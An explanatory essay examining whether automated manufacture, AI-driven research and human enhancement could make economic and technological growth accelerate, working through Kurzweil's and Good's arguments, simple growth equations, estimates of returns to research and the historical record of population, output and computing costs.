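# Accelerating returns: whether automated manufacture, better machines and more capable people could speed each other up

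## What the argument claims

Accelerating returns is the claim that each stage of technology provides better means of building the next, so progress speeds up. The best-known statement of this claim is *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, by the American inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001).

In one form of the claim, automated factories make better computers and machines, which engineers use to design better factories and people in general use to become more capable. Each round then starts from a higher level than the last. Parts of this have been true since the first machine shops, and the world economy has grown for two centuries without runaway growth. A round that needed few or no people for manufacturing, and perhaps few for design, would be new. Economists, engineers and futurists disagree about whether growth would then continue as before, speed up, or keep speeding up for decades. Most of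 the disagreement is about whether particular steps will stay slow.

### A circle with four links

A feedback loop is a process whose output becomes an input to its next round. The industrial loop has more parts than a simple one like a savings account, where interest earns interest.

The argument starts with machines making machines. Capital is economists' word for the machines, buildings and other durable things that firms use to produce goods, and most of it already comes out of factories full of other capital. But people still load, repair, assemble and supervise, so doubling the machines without doubling the workforce does not double the output. With full automation, doubling the factories, along with the mines and power stations that supply them, would also double the production of new factories, and there would be no need to wait a generation for more workers.

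The machines also get better, because computing and manufacture improve each other. Better factories make finer and cheaper chips, and chips run the simulations, design software and control systems that make factories more precise. A factory from the second round should therefore produce more per tonne of steel or hour of operation than the factory that built it.

Some of what these factories make improves people, either by giving them external tools, software or interfaces (augmentation) or by changing their bodies or brains (enhancement). An engineer with a good simulation package is augmented, while one with a memory-improving drug or a brain implant would be enhanced. More capable people then design better machines, which in turn improve the factories.

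Computer design is the everyday example. Engineers drew the circuits of the first electronic computers on paper, and technicians wired them by hand. As late as the early 1970s, draughtsmen were cutting the patterns for microprocessors out of sheets of plastic film. Today software places and connects nearly all of the tens of billions of transistors in a large processor, and nobody could finish designing the next generation of computers without the current one. But although design software has improved enormously, chips have also become far harder to design, and whether the industry speeds up depends on which of these changes is faster.

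The argument is strongest when no single link needs a very large gain. Suppose that one cycle yields 20% more machines, machines that are 20% more productive, people who are 20% more capable, and designs that are 20% better for a given amount of talent. If those gains multiply, the combined result is slightly more than a doubling (1.2 to the fourth power is 2.07). But they may not multiply. If the links work more like stations on an assembly line, the slowest one limits the rest, and improving three links achieves very little while the fourth is stuck. Much of the disagreement between optimists and sceptics is about which of these two cases applies.

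The circle also contains shorter loops that could run on their own. In an industrial explosion, automated factories would build more and better automated factories, and physical production would grow rapidly as a result. In an intelligence explosion, AI would do the research that improves AI, and so would improve rapidly. Either could begin without any change in human abilities. An intelligence explosion is much easier to imagine with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do people's cognitive work at a competitive cost.

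### Where the idea comes from

The British statistician I. J. Good gave an early and much-quoted statement of the design half of the circle in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would then "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

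It follows from the definition that the machine could design better machines, but the premises don't establish that this would lead to an explosion. Neither premise specifies how much better the next machine would be, how long it would take to design, or whether the one after that would be harder still. If each machine took longer to design and brought a smaller improvement, the premises would still hold, but progress would become very slow. The argument also covers only design, and people or machines would still have to mine the copper and build the chip plant. Good thought that designing such a machine would first require a better understanding of the human brain or human thought, and he devoted much of the paper to a theory of how the brain stores memory and meaning.

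Kurzweil's version, which he presented in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and again in the 2001 essay, is broader. In the essay he treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution and describes two feedback loops at work in both. In the first, each stage produces better methods than the last one had, and the next stage builds on them. He concludes that the returns of the process, such as its speed or cost-effectiveness, grow exponentially. In the second, success attracts resources. As computation, for example, becomes more cost-effective, people put more money and effort into advancing it, and he expects the rate of exponential growth itself to grow exponentially as a result.

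Better tools can, in principle, keep improving tools, but an industry's share of resources cannot keep rising. An industry that takes 1% of the world's investment can multiply its share by at most a hundred, which is fewer than seven doublings. After that, its budget grows only as fast as total investment. Attracting resources can therefore produce a long burst of speed, but the burst lasts only if the industry's products make the whole economy grow faster, which is the point in dispute.

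Kurzweil answers the objection that every technology eventually reaches its limits. He argues that any single method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, gives exponential growth until it exhausts its potential, and then a change of method (a "paradigm shift") lets the growth continue. He expected transistor shrinking to end by 2019 and computing to keep improving by other means. This may well be right as a description of how computing has developed, but treating it as a law assumes that a successor will always arrive, and promptly. Kurzweil bases that assumption on the historical record, which doesn't guarantee that it will hold in the future.

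Kurzweil also includes people in the feedback loop. He asks what a thousand scientists would achieve if each were a thousand times more intelligent than today's and thought a thousand times faster. One year would be like a millennium for them, and they would spend some of it making themselves more intelligent still. At a million times the intelligence and speed, he writes, an hour would bring a century of progress. The arithmetic is right (a million hours is about 114 years), but it assumes that progress speeds up as much as thinking does. A metallurgist who thinks a million times faster still has to wait for the furnace to cool. Kurzweil uses the word Singularity for the period when change is too fast for unaided people to follow. He traces the word to the mathematician John von Neumann in the 1950s and the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge in the 1980s.

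By 2002, the idea that new products could make people more capable had official backing in the United States. That year Mihail Roco and William Sims Bainbridge, both of the National Science Foundation, edited *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*, a report that grew out of a government-sponsored workshop. They argued that nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science were merging, and could improve human abilities within a decade or two through faster learning, sharper senses and direct interfaces between brains and machines. (The engineer Douglas Engelbart had proposed using computers to augment human intellect forty years earlier.) The report is good evidence of what informed experts hoped for in 2002, but its forecasts and proposals are weak evidence of how large the gains would be.

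### Growing, speeding up, and speeding up for a long time

"Progress is accelerating" can mean several things, and it is easy to offer evidence for the mildest as though it supported the strongest.

The mildest claim is that exponential growth continues. At a continuous growth rate of *g* per year, a quantity doubles every 0.69/*g* years, so an economy growing at 5% a year doubles about every 14 years for as long as the rate holds. Such an economy adds more each year than it did the year before, so its progress gets faster in the everyday sense, but its doubling time stays constant.

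A stronger claim is that growth accelerates, meaning that each doubling takes less time than the one before. In the simplest case, the doubling time shrinks by a fixed fraction with each doubling, and mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that each trip round the circle doubles output and the first takes ten years. If every later trip also takes ten years, growth is exponential, at about 7% a year. If each trip takes a tenth less time than the last (10 years, then 9, then 8.1), growth accelerates. The accelerating economy reaches sixteen times its original size in about 34 years and the exponential one in 40, a gap that would be easy to miss in a noisy historical record. The gap is much larger by the twentieth doubling, a millionfold increase, which the accelerating economy completes in year 88 and the exponential one in year 200. If the acceleration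 continued at the same rate, infinitely many more doublings would occur before year 100. That is physically impossible, so the pattern has to break at some point.

The strongest claim is that growth would keep speeding up for a long time, with no foreseeable limit. Four rounds of acceleration would be little evidence that there will be twenty. Someone could accept that an automated economy would speed up at first and still expect it to level off after a few doublings.

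Kurzweil moves between these claims. He predicts that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate, based on his statement that the rate of progress doubles every decade. If the first decade runs at twice the 2001 rate, the second at four times, and so on up to 1,024 times in the tenth, the total is 20,460 years. (Starting at the 2001 rate instead halves the total.) The doubling time stays at ten years throughout, so this result requires only ordinary exponential growth, not acceleration in the stricter sense. Kurzweil also makes the stricter claim, writing that the rate of exponential growth is itself growing. But he says that growth rates "remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large", and his equations also give finite rates.

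Kurzweil applies one law to computing speed per dollar, the frequency of paradigm shifts and the "order" of information, meaning how well the information fits a purpose. These need not grow at the same rate. A thousandfold fall in the price of computation does not make houses, medicines or engineers a thousand times cheaper, so anyone who claims acceleration has to say what is supposed to accelerate.

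### Six assumptions

For the full circle to keep accelerating, six things have to be true.

1. Machines can supply nearly all their own parts. The measure of this is closure, the share of its own parts, materials and operations that a production system can supply without outside help. If a factory complex has to buy in 5% of what goes into each copy of itself, then in the long run the copies can multiply only as fast as the outside supply of that 5%.
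2. Owners reinvest the output. A machine tool that makes parts for washing machines adds nothing to the stock of machine tools. Some output must also go on replacing what wears out before the stock can grow at all.
3. Design improves faster than it gets harder. Economists measure returns to research by how much a technology improves when the cumulative research effort put into it doubles. If the easy improvements come first and the rest cost more and more, better designers may do no more than keep the old pace.
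4. People's gains arrive soon enough to matter. New software can spread within a year or two, but a child takes more than twenty years to become an experienced engineer. If factories doubled every year, an improvement in schooling would reach the design office about a millionfold too late.
5. No essential step stays slow. Candidates include clinical trials, construction, experiments that take as long as they take, and legal approval. How much a slow step matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input, such as machines, can stand in for another, such as human work.
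6. Energy and materials suffice. Ten doublings of output multiply the demand for both by about a thousand, unless each unit of output comes to need less of them.

The milder claims require less than the full list. Growth can continue with closure far from complete, as it has since the industrial revolution, because people do whatever the machines cannot. A few rounds of acceleration would require reinvestment, decent returns to research and some way around the slow steps, but energy and materials might not limit growth until later. The assumption about people's gains matters only while people do the designing. If AGI took over that work, human training times would no longer matter, and the pace would depend much more on whichever physical and legal steps remained slow.

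## When a feedback loop accelerates and when it only grows

A feedback loop can keep growing without speeding up. To speed up, machines have to get cheaper to build, or better at building, as the loop repeats. A few equations show how much cheaper or better they must get. These equations are far simpler than any real industry and are mainly useful for showing which quantities matter.

### Machines that only copy themselves

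Let $K$ be the number of machines in a fully automated industry, and suppose that each one adds $c$ machines a year to the stock after making up for wear. Then

$$K' = cK$$

where $K'$ is the rate at which the stock grows. This is exponential growth with a doubling time of $0.69/c$ years, or one year if $c$ is 0.69. Taking people out of the factory might raise $c$ a great deal, but the doubling time would then stay at its new, shorter value for as long as the equation held.

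This is because a bigger stock also takes more work to double. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a research note from a group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, gives an example. Suppose 200 units of input produce 20 units of output, and the owners reinvest a tenth of that output. Inputs grow by 2 units, or 1%. If 400 units of input produce 40 units of output, inputs grow by 4 units, which is still 1%. But if 400 units of input produce 80 units of output, inputs grow by 8 units, or 2%. So a loop accelerates when doubling its inputs more than doubles its output.

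### Machines that get cheaper

Manufacturers usually learn to make a product more cheaply as they make more of it. Economists call this pattern an experience curve, or Wright's law: unit cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Suppose the cost of a machine falls in proportion to $K^{-b}$, with the stock standing in for cumulative production. The existing machines can then build $K^b$ times as many new ones as before, and the equation becomes

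$$K' = cK^{1+b}$$

The growth rate is now $cK^b$, which rises with the stock. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) applies the same reasoning to robots, whose growth rate doubles if they become twice as easy to make.

Take a starting growth rate of 0.69 a year and $b = 1/3$, which means that cost halves every three doublings. Starting from one unit of machines, the solution is

$$K = (1 - bct)^{-1/b}$$

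The first doubling takes about 0.89 years, less than a full year because the growth rate is already rising. Each later doubling takes 0.79 times as long as the one before, so the second takes 0.71 years, the third 0.56, and the tenth about six weeks. As with the shrinking trips round the circle, these times have a finite sum, so the formula diverges (it gives an infinite stock) after 4.3 years. With $b = 1/10$, so that each doubling cuts the cost by only 7%, it diverges after 14.4 years.

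These figures illustrate the arithmetic and are not a forecast. The formula must fail by the date at which it diverges, and it would fail well before then. By the thirtieth doubling in the faster example, a billionfold increase, the machines would have to double in under ten hours, including all the necessary mining and freight. The calculation does show that a modest experience curve can turn steady growth into accelerating growth, if the curve continues.

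The measured curves vary widely. In 2013, Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer and colleagues published a comparison of cost and production records for 62 technologies, and Forethought took the ranges in the table's second column from their data. The other columns are calculated from the formula, again with a starting growth rate of 0.69.

| Group of technologies | Doublings of production that halve the cost | Fall in cost per doubling | Years until the formula diverges |
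|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1 to 2.5 | 50% to 24% | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 | 50% to 7% | 1.4 to 14.4 |
| Energy | 2 to 10 | 29% to 7% | 2.9 to 14.4 |
| Other, mostly electrical | 2 to 5 | 29% to 13% | 2.9 to 7.2 |

There is very little evidence for robots themselves. Forethought found one estimate, from the investment firm ARK Invest, that cost halves with every doubling, but ARK does not supply the raw data. Forethought itself guesses that the number of robots would double between one and five times before their growth rate doubled.

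It is also hard to infer cause and effect from these curves. Costs might fall because firms produce more, or they might fall by a steady percentage each year for other reasons, such as outside research, while production happens to grow. When production grows exponentially, both explanations predict the same pattern of costs. Nagy and colleagues found that production had usually grown roughly exponentially, and that forecasts based on production were only slightly better than forecasts based on time alone.

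This matters because an automated industry would break the old link between production and time. Suppose the cost of a machine halves every three years, regardless of how many the factories build. Then $K' = ce^{ht}K$, where $h$ is the annual rate at which costs fall (0.23 here). After two years the stock has grown 5.8-fold, against 6.4-fold when costs follow production, a difference that would be hard to detect statistically. At 4.3 years, when the production-based formula has diverged, the calendar-based one gives a 170-fold increase and a doubling time of about four and a half months. This growth is still very fast and still accelerates, but it never diverges, and the falling costs that speed it up come from outside the loop.

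### Kurzweil's equations

Kurzweil's mathematics has the same structure. Kurzweil writes $V$ for the power of computers per unit of cost and $W$ for the world's knowledge of how to build them. He assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, and that each year's addition to knowledge is proportional to power:

$$V = C_1W, \qquad W' = C_2V$$

Substituting one into the other gives $W' = C_1C_2W$, the equation for machines that only copy themselves, so growth is plain exponential. Kurzweil acknowledges this and calls it a "regular Moore's Law", after the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

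To get acceleration he adds $N$, the amount of money people spend on computation, and assumes that it grows exponentially by itself. Knowledge now grows in proportion to spending times power:

$$W' = C_2NV = C_1C_2NW$$

The growth rate of knowledge is therefore $C_1C_2N$, which rises exponentially because spending does, so knowledge grows as a double exponential. (The solution Kurzweil prints has time squared in the exponent, which is slower than a double exponential, but his equations do imply the result he describes.) The acceleration comes entirely from his assumption about spending. The model doesn't explain why spending grows, and the limit on an industry's share of investment implies that spending can't outgrow the economy forever.

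Kurzweil assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, and he considers this conservative because separate innovations multiply each other's effects. A better circuit and a better processor layout together give more than the sum of their gains. That is fair, and if power rose faster than knowledge, his first pair of equations would accelerate without any help from spending. But he also assumes, generously, that a given amount of computing always adds the same amount to knowledge, however much engineers already know.

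His own data suggest otherwise. The growth rate of the curve he fits to twentieth-century computers is 3.4 times as high in 2000 as in 1900. In his equations the growth rate is proportional to spending, so spending on computing should also have risen 3.4-fold over the century. It must have risen far more than that, because the market in 1900 consisted largely of adding machines and punched-card tabulators, and by 2000 computing was one of the world's largest industries. The most natural explanation is that progress got harder over time, which his model doesn't include.

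### Designs that get harder to improve

A more realistic model needs two additions: people, whose numbers don't double along with the machines, and research that gets harder. Let $M$ be the stock of machines and $D$ the quality of their designs, measured so that doubling $D$ doubles what the same machines and people can produce. The number of people stays fixed. Then

$$M' = sDM^{\alpha}, \qquad D' = M^{\lambda}D^{\varphi}$$

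In the first equation, which describes production, owners reinvest a share $s$ of the output, and machines do a share $\alpha$ of the work. If $\alpha$ is 0.35, 1% more machines raise output by 0.35%, because people do the other 65% of the work and their number hasn't changed. Economists usually estimate $\alpha$ from the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital, which is about a third. With designs frozen, the equation becomes $K' = cK$ again if machines do all the work ($\alpha = 1$), but at any lower $\alpha$ each new machine adds less output than the last and growth slows toward zero.

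The second equation describes research, under the assumption that machines do all of it. The exponent $\lambda$ measures how strongly research output responds to extra effort. It is usually below 1, since a second laboratory working on the same problem will duplicate some of the first one's work. The exponent $\varphi$ measures how existing knowledge affects the search for more. If $\varphi = 1$, a constant research effort improves designs by a constant percentage every year, which is in effect what Kurzweil assumes. If $\varphi$ is below 1, the same effort brings a smaller percentage improvement each year, and $1-\varphi$ measures how quickly the search gets harder.

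Whether this loop accelerates depends on which of two effects of a better design is stronger. The growth rate of designs is $M^{\lambda}/D^{1-\varphi}$, so doubling $D$ makes research $2^{1-\varphi}$ times harder, or eight times harder if $1-\varphi = 3$. To keep designs improving at the old rate, $M^{\lambda}$ then has to rise eightfold, which takes 16 times as many machines if $\lambda = 0.75$.

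Doubling $D$ also helps to build those machines. Their stock grows at a rate of $sD/M^{1-\alpha}$, so after $D$ doubles, it can expand by a factor of $2^{1/(1-\alpha)}$ before its growth rate falls to its previous level. At $\alpha = 0.35$ that factor is only 2.9, short of the 16 that research needs, so progress slows. At $\alpha = 0.9$ it is 1,024, which is more than enough. The break-even point is $\alpha = 0.75$, where the factor is 16.

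In general, the loop accelerates if $1/(1-\alpha)$ is greater than $(1-\varphi)/\lambda$. Rearranged, the condition is

$$\lambda > (1-\alpha)(1-\varphi)$$

With the numbers above, $\lambda$ is 0.75, compared with a right-hand side of 1.95 at $\alpha = 0.35$ and 0.3 at $\alpha = 0.9$. In the long run, each doubling of the machines takes about 23% longer than the last in the first case and about 7% less time in the second. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023, revised 2025), a review of economists' models, gives the same condition in different symbols.

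The reinvestment share $s$ does not appear in the condition, so saving more makes an economy grow faster for a while but can't turn a loop that slows down into one that speeds up. Exponential growth is a special case that requires the two sides of the condition to be exactly equal. Rich economies have nonetheless grown at a fairly steady rate for a long time. The usual explanation is that the number of researchers has kept rising, partly because the population has, and that this growth from outside the loop has offset the slowdown that the loop would have had on its own.

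Moving from $\alpha = 0.35$ to $\alpha = 0.9$ is an enormous change. It would mean that people did a tenth of the work of production, where today they do about two thirds. The equations also treat $\alpha$ as a fixed number however many machines there are, which amounts to assuming that machines can stand in for people fairly easily. If some human task is hard to do without, its share of the cost will rise as machines multiply, and the loop will weaken. (This is where the elasticity of substitution comes in.)

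### Measuring the returns to research

Dividing both sides of the condition by $1-\varphi$ makes it easier to compare with data. The ratio $\lambda/(1-\varphi)$ is the returns to research, measured in doublings of the technology per doubling of cumulative effort. The loop accelerates if the returns to research exceed the share of production that people still do.

The best-known measurements of research productivity come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues, who divided the growth rate of a technology by the number of researchers working on it. This figure fell in field after field. In many earlier growth models, it stays level, so a constant number of researchers can sustain constant exponential growth. According to *Is Our Research Productivity In Decline?* (2022), which summarises their findings, keeping up Moore's law took 18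 times as many researchers as in 1971, and research productivity in the economy as a whole halved every 13 years.

For chips, the decline is compatible with very high returns, even though it seems to count strongly against accelerating returns. An 18-fold increase in research effort is about four doublings. Chips went through about 20 doublings over roughly the same four decades, so each doubling of effort produced around five doublings of the technology. Trammell and Korinek give the same figure. Their figure for the whole economy, also from Bloom and colleagues' estimates, is about 1/3. Research effort that doubles every 13 years grows by a little over 5% a year, and a third of that is about 1.8%, a familiar rate of productivity growth for a rich country.

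With returns of 1/3 and fully automated research, machines would have to do more than two thirds of the work in production for growth to accelerate. The worked example used slightly more pessimistic returns of 0.75/3, or 1/4. Trammell and Korinek also discuss a more optimistic estimate by Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu, who argue that the average researcher has become less able as research has drawn in a larger share of the population, which explains part of the apparent decline. Correcting for this gives returns of about 3/5 and lowers the threshold to 40% of production. Automated research would avoid this fall in average ability, because its owners could run many copies of the best system.

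An $\alpha$ of 40% is not far above today's level, but the world economy is not close to accelerating, because machines do only part of today's research. In a mixed research workforce, the exponent on machines in the second equation would be much smaller than $\lambda$, so the threshold for production would be higher.

If machines took over research but production still depended on people, growth would accelerate only if returns to research exceeded 1, which is a much stricter condition. Trammell and Korinek calculate that with returns of 1/3, automating research alone would raise long-run growth from a third of the rate of population growth to half of it, and that growth would eventually fade if the population stayed constant. There could still be a large temporary burst of growth. They estimate that if AI software were as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could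 run about 10 million virtual researchers. That is about as many as there are human researchers in the world, and the stock of chips has been doubling roughly every ten months.

Bloom and colleagues' estimates give the ratio $\lambda/(1-\varphi)$, but don't show whether $\lambda$ and $1-\varphi$ are both large or both small. If both are small, adding researchers speeds up research very little, perhaps because experiments have to happen one after another. Trammell and Korinek describe an extreme version in which the growth rate of technology can't exceed a fixed limit, however many researchers there are. Fully automated production would still accelerate in that case, because designs would keep improving at a steady rate. But the growth would be double-exponential, like Kurzweil's, and would not diverge in finite time.

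The figure for chips is especially hard to interpret. *Below the Surface* (2026), a paper on the resilience of science, notes that chipmakers face both rising production costs and atomic-scale physical limits, and that the two are hard to separate. More research effort can make up for rising costs, at least for a while, but it can't change the size of atoms. The chip industry has also borrowed heavily from optics, chemistry and software. If much of its progress came from research that other industries paid for, then the true returns to chip research are lower than 5.

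Experience curves count doublings of production, but Bloom and colleagues measured research effort. Forethought lists their results, 3 doublings to halve costs in the whole economy and 0.2 for Moore's law, next to the experience curves as though both counted production. The figure of 3 justifies the $b = 1/3$ of the earlier example only if research grows in step with the number of machines.

### Several weak loops can make a strong one

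Borrowing between industries makes the returns to any one field harder to measure, but it also strengthens the case for acceleration. Two fields can accelerate together even if the returns in each are too low for it to accelerate alone. Suppose AI systems do the research on both chips and software, and the effective number of AI researchers is proportional to chip performance times software efficiency. If returns to research are 0.6 in each field, doubling the cumulative effort in both multiplies chip performance and software efficiency by about 1.5 each. The effective number of researchers then grows about 2.3-fold, because the two returns in effect add to 1.2. This growth exceeds the doubling in cumulative effort, so progress speeds up.

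*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, working paper, May 2026) extends this reasoning to a network of research sectors. Its model has a technological feedback loop, in which research and automation in one sector make research in others more productive, and an economic one, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas, even if neither is strong enough alone.

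In their simulation, which they calibrated to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. A singularity here is the point at which the formula diverges, and it calls for the same caution as the 4.3 years above. The six years also start from full automation of software research, which they assume rather than predict. I think the 5% is the more useful finding, because it suggests that a small amount of automation across the economy can make a loop accelerate when it otherwise would not. In their model, the result holds despite bottlenecks, provided that the automation of tasks advances fast enough.

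The strength of the loops in practice is much less clear. For software, Forethought cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation), 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for programs that solve logical problems. These fall on both sides of the threshold of 1, and Forethought puts the chance that software research alone could sustain acceleration at about 50%. Its estimate rises to about 90% when chip design and automated chip production are included. Both probabilities are informal judgements that leave out regulation and other human obstacles.

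Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model current AI research in a more recent paper, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They draw it as a diagram of arrows, each with a number for how strongly one quantity affects another. Multiplying the numbers along a loop gives that loop's strength, and adding up the loops' strengths gives a total. If the total is below 1, growth dies out without outside support; if it's above 1, growth accelerates on its own. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests, and estimate that each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for the loop to sustain its own acceleration. Their rough estimate of the actual effect since coding agents appeared is 9%.

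So the loop seems to fall short at present, though the authors see evidence that it is getting stronger. Both numbers are rough. In a note from METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, two of the authors call the calibration "very loose" and describe it as a first draft. They say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They also list several things that could stop one early, including shortages of data and of computing power for experiments, but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

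The strength of a loop is also hard to judge from the speed of progress. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which more productive research speeds up progress without changing whether the process amplifies itself, much as a higher reinvestment share does in the equations for machines and designs. Progress can therefore be rapid in a loop that is too weak to accelerate. A loop can also pass the threshold some time before the growth rate visibly changes, then drop below it again as research gets harder. If organisations share their improvements, the field as a whole can pass the threshold even when no single organisation does.

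## Whether technology has accelerated so far

In theory the loop could slow down, hold steady or speed up, and only the historical record can show which has happened. That record includes world population, output per person, computing per dollar and, recently, the abilities of AI systems. These measures don't all show the same trend, and some of the older figures are partly guesswork.

### Ten thousand years of growth

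Until about 1800 most people lived near subsistence, and extra output mostly went to feeding extra people, so population is a fair guide to how fast the early economy grew. The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, tested a feedback loop against population estimates going back to one million BC. Ideas aren't used up when someone uses them, so a larger population, which has more people to think of things, should improve its technology faster. Better technology then feeds a larger population. If both steps hold, the growth rate of the population $P$ should be proportional to its size:

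$$P' = cP^2$$

This is the equation for machines that get cheaper, with $b = 1$, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Kremer found that population did grow roughly like this over most of history. He also compared societies that had no contact with each other after the seas rose at the end of the last ice age, such as those of the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. The ones that started with more people had faster technological change. This comparison depends less on guesses about the population in any given century, but it has only a handful of cases, and the societies differed in many other ways, including their crops and animals.

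World population took about 123 years to go from one billion to two billion, and only 47 years to double again to four billion, in 1974. If the pattern had held, the next doubling would have taken about 24 years, but it took 48.

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, applied the same kind of analysis to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. His equation includes random shocks and lets the growth rate rise with the level of output, an effect whose strength he estimates from the data. In the latest version, Roodman (2026) finds that an explosion of world output is all but inevitable under the fitted model, with a median date of 2047. According to a colleague's post, *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, the model gave even odds of growth reaching 30% a year by 2043. At that rate the world economy would double in under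 three years.

Roodman does not present 2047 as a simple forecast. Infinite output is physically impossible, and when he adds natural resources to the model in his 2020 draft, the explosion ends in an implosion. He takes the good fit more as a sign that the human system is unstable than as a sign that growth is destined to rise. He also points out that economic theory explains accelerating growth more easily than constant growth, which needs two quantities to balance exactly.

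The model may fit the data a little too well. Most observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of its predictions, but only about a fifth would if it had the amount of randomness right. So the data are smoother than the model predicts, perhaps because nobody measured the output of the medieval world and historians have had to fill the gaps with smooth estimates. According to Hanson (2000), the economic historian Brad De Long built one long series from a simple linear relation he found between population growth and output per person from about 1850 to 1950. He used that relation to infer output in earlier periods from population growth. The early part of such a series largely restates population estimates, so it can't count as independent confirmation of Kremer.

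Hanson himself reads the record as a few long periods of steady growth separated by abrupt jumps. On his estimates, the economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting and gathering, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. The early data are too poor to rule out either a smooth curve or a few jumps. If growth follows a smooth curve, the growth rate should have risen noticeably in the past century. On Hanson's reading, it could have stayed steady for a long time, and that would be little help in predicting when the next jump might come.

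### Steady growth in the richest countries

Trammell and Korinek plot two of these series on a logarithmic scale, where steady growth appears as a straight line. Output per person in the United States since 1820 is close to a straight line. World output per person since 1500 curves upward, which they attribute to countries industrialising at different times.

That explanation could account for much of the acceleration since 1800. If ten equal countries each stagnated until they industrialised and then grew at 2% a year, with one starting every twenty years, world growth would rise from zero to 2% over about two centuries, even though no country sped up after its initial jump. World growth would stop rising once the last country had industrialised. The actual record is messier, but world growth has stopped rising. By the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates, world output grew almost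 5% a year between 1950 and 1973, and it has grown 3% to 3.5% a year since.

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, offers an explanation for both the long acceleration and the 150 years of roughly constant growth in the leading economies. For most of the past 10,000 years, people, capital and technology could all grow together, because more output led to more people, who had more ideas. Then, in the demographic transition, richer families chose to have fewer children, so more output no longer led to more people.

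If this is right, history supports a conditional version of accelerating returns. Growth sped up while more output could expand every important input, and stopped speeding up when it could no longer expand the number of people. Machines that did people's work would restore that feedback, because an economy can build more machines whenever it has output to spare. A critic in the forum discussion of *Modeling the Human Trajectory* argues that the old model matched the data and then stopped matching, as models of early growth usually do, and that no deeper explanation is needed. But Davidson's explanation identifies why the model stopped working, and the critic accepts that families' choices changed. Their main disagreement is over whether machines could have the effect on growth that a rising population once had, which can't be settled from old population figures.

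The more recent record is worse for accelerating returns. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), the economist Robert Gordon estimates that output per hour in the United States grew by 2.8% a year between 1920 and 1970, but by only 1.6% between 1970 and 2014. Computers went from rare to universal in the slower period. In American manufacturing, where one would expect automation to show first, official figures put growth in output per hour at about 3% a year in the two decades before 2007, but output per hour in the early 2020s was hardly higher than in 2010. Much of the earlier growth came from one industry, computers and electronics, because statisticians count a faster chip as more output.

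Quiggin (2012), in *Singularity review repost*, argues that people whose lives centre on computers mistake their own experience for everyone's, and that technological change outside computing and communications has "slowed to a crawl". For example, he says the average American spends more time in the car commuting and shopping than a generation ago, and often travels more slowly.

Kurzweil answers this kind of objection by saying that people overlook exponential growth until it is large. Hardly anyone noticed when the internet grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes in two years in the 1980s, but everyone noticed a decade later when it grew from 20 million to 80 million in the same length of time. He has a point, because an industry adds to national growth roughly in proportion to its size. A technology that makes up 1% of the economy and improves by 30% a year adds only about 0.3 percentage points.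 But his answer was more persuasive in 2001 than it is now, because computing has since become a far larger part of life and productivity growth in rich countries has not risen. Official statistics surely miss some of the value of free maps and search engines, but they also missed much of the value of electric light and antibiotics. Mismeasurement could explain the slowdown only if the statistics miss more now than they used to.

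### Kurzweil's computers

The best evidence for accelerating returns comes from computing. Kurzweil plotted 49 well-known twentieth-century calculators and computers by how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation. The machines used five successive kinds of hardware: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. The points curve upward on a logarithmic scale. Computing per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

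This is acceleration in the strict sense, and no single invention can explain it, because it continued through four changes of hardware. It is an impressive record of what happened in the twentieth century. Choosing famous machines favours those that were good value when new, but it doesn't obviously bias the slope.

His projections can be tested against later data. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy about $2 \times 10^{16}$ calculations a second, his estimate for a human brain, around 2023. In late 2022 Nvidia released the RTX 4090, a graphics card that cost $1,599, or a little under $1,000 in 2000 dollars. It performs about $8 \times 10^{13}$ standard 32-bit calculations a second, or $7 \times 10^{14}$ of the less precise 8-bit kind that neural networks can use. Kurzweil had neural networks in mind, so the 8-bit figure is probably the fairer one. The forecast was too high by a factor of about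 30 on that figure, or 240 on the 32-bit one.

His forecast was 30 times too high, which puts it only about six years out, better than most long-range forecasts. He was less accurate about the shape of the curve. His formula has the doubling time for computing per dollar falling from 1.2 years in 2000 to 0.9 years in 2023. Measured from his formula's value for 2000, it actually doubled every 1.3 to 1.5 years, and the 1.3-year figure partly reflects a switch to less precise arithmetic. This is a rough check based on one graphics card, but it suggests that growth stayed exponential and the doubling time stopped shrinking.

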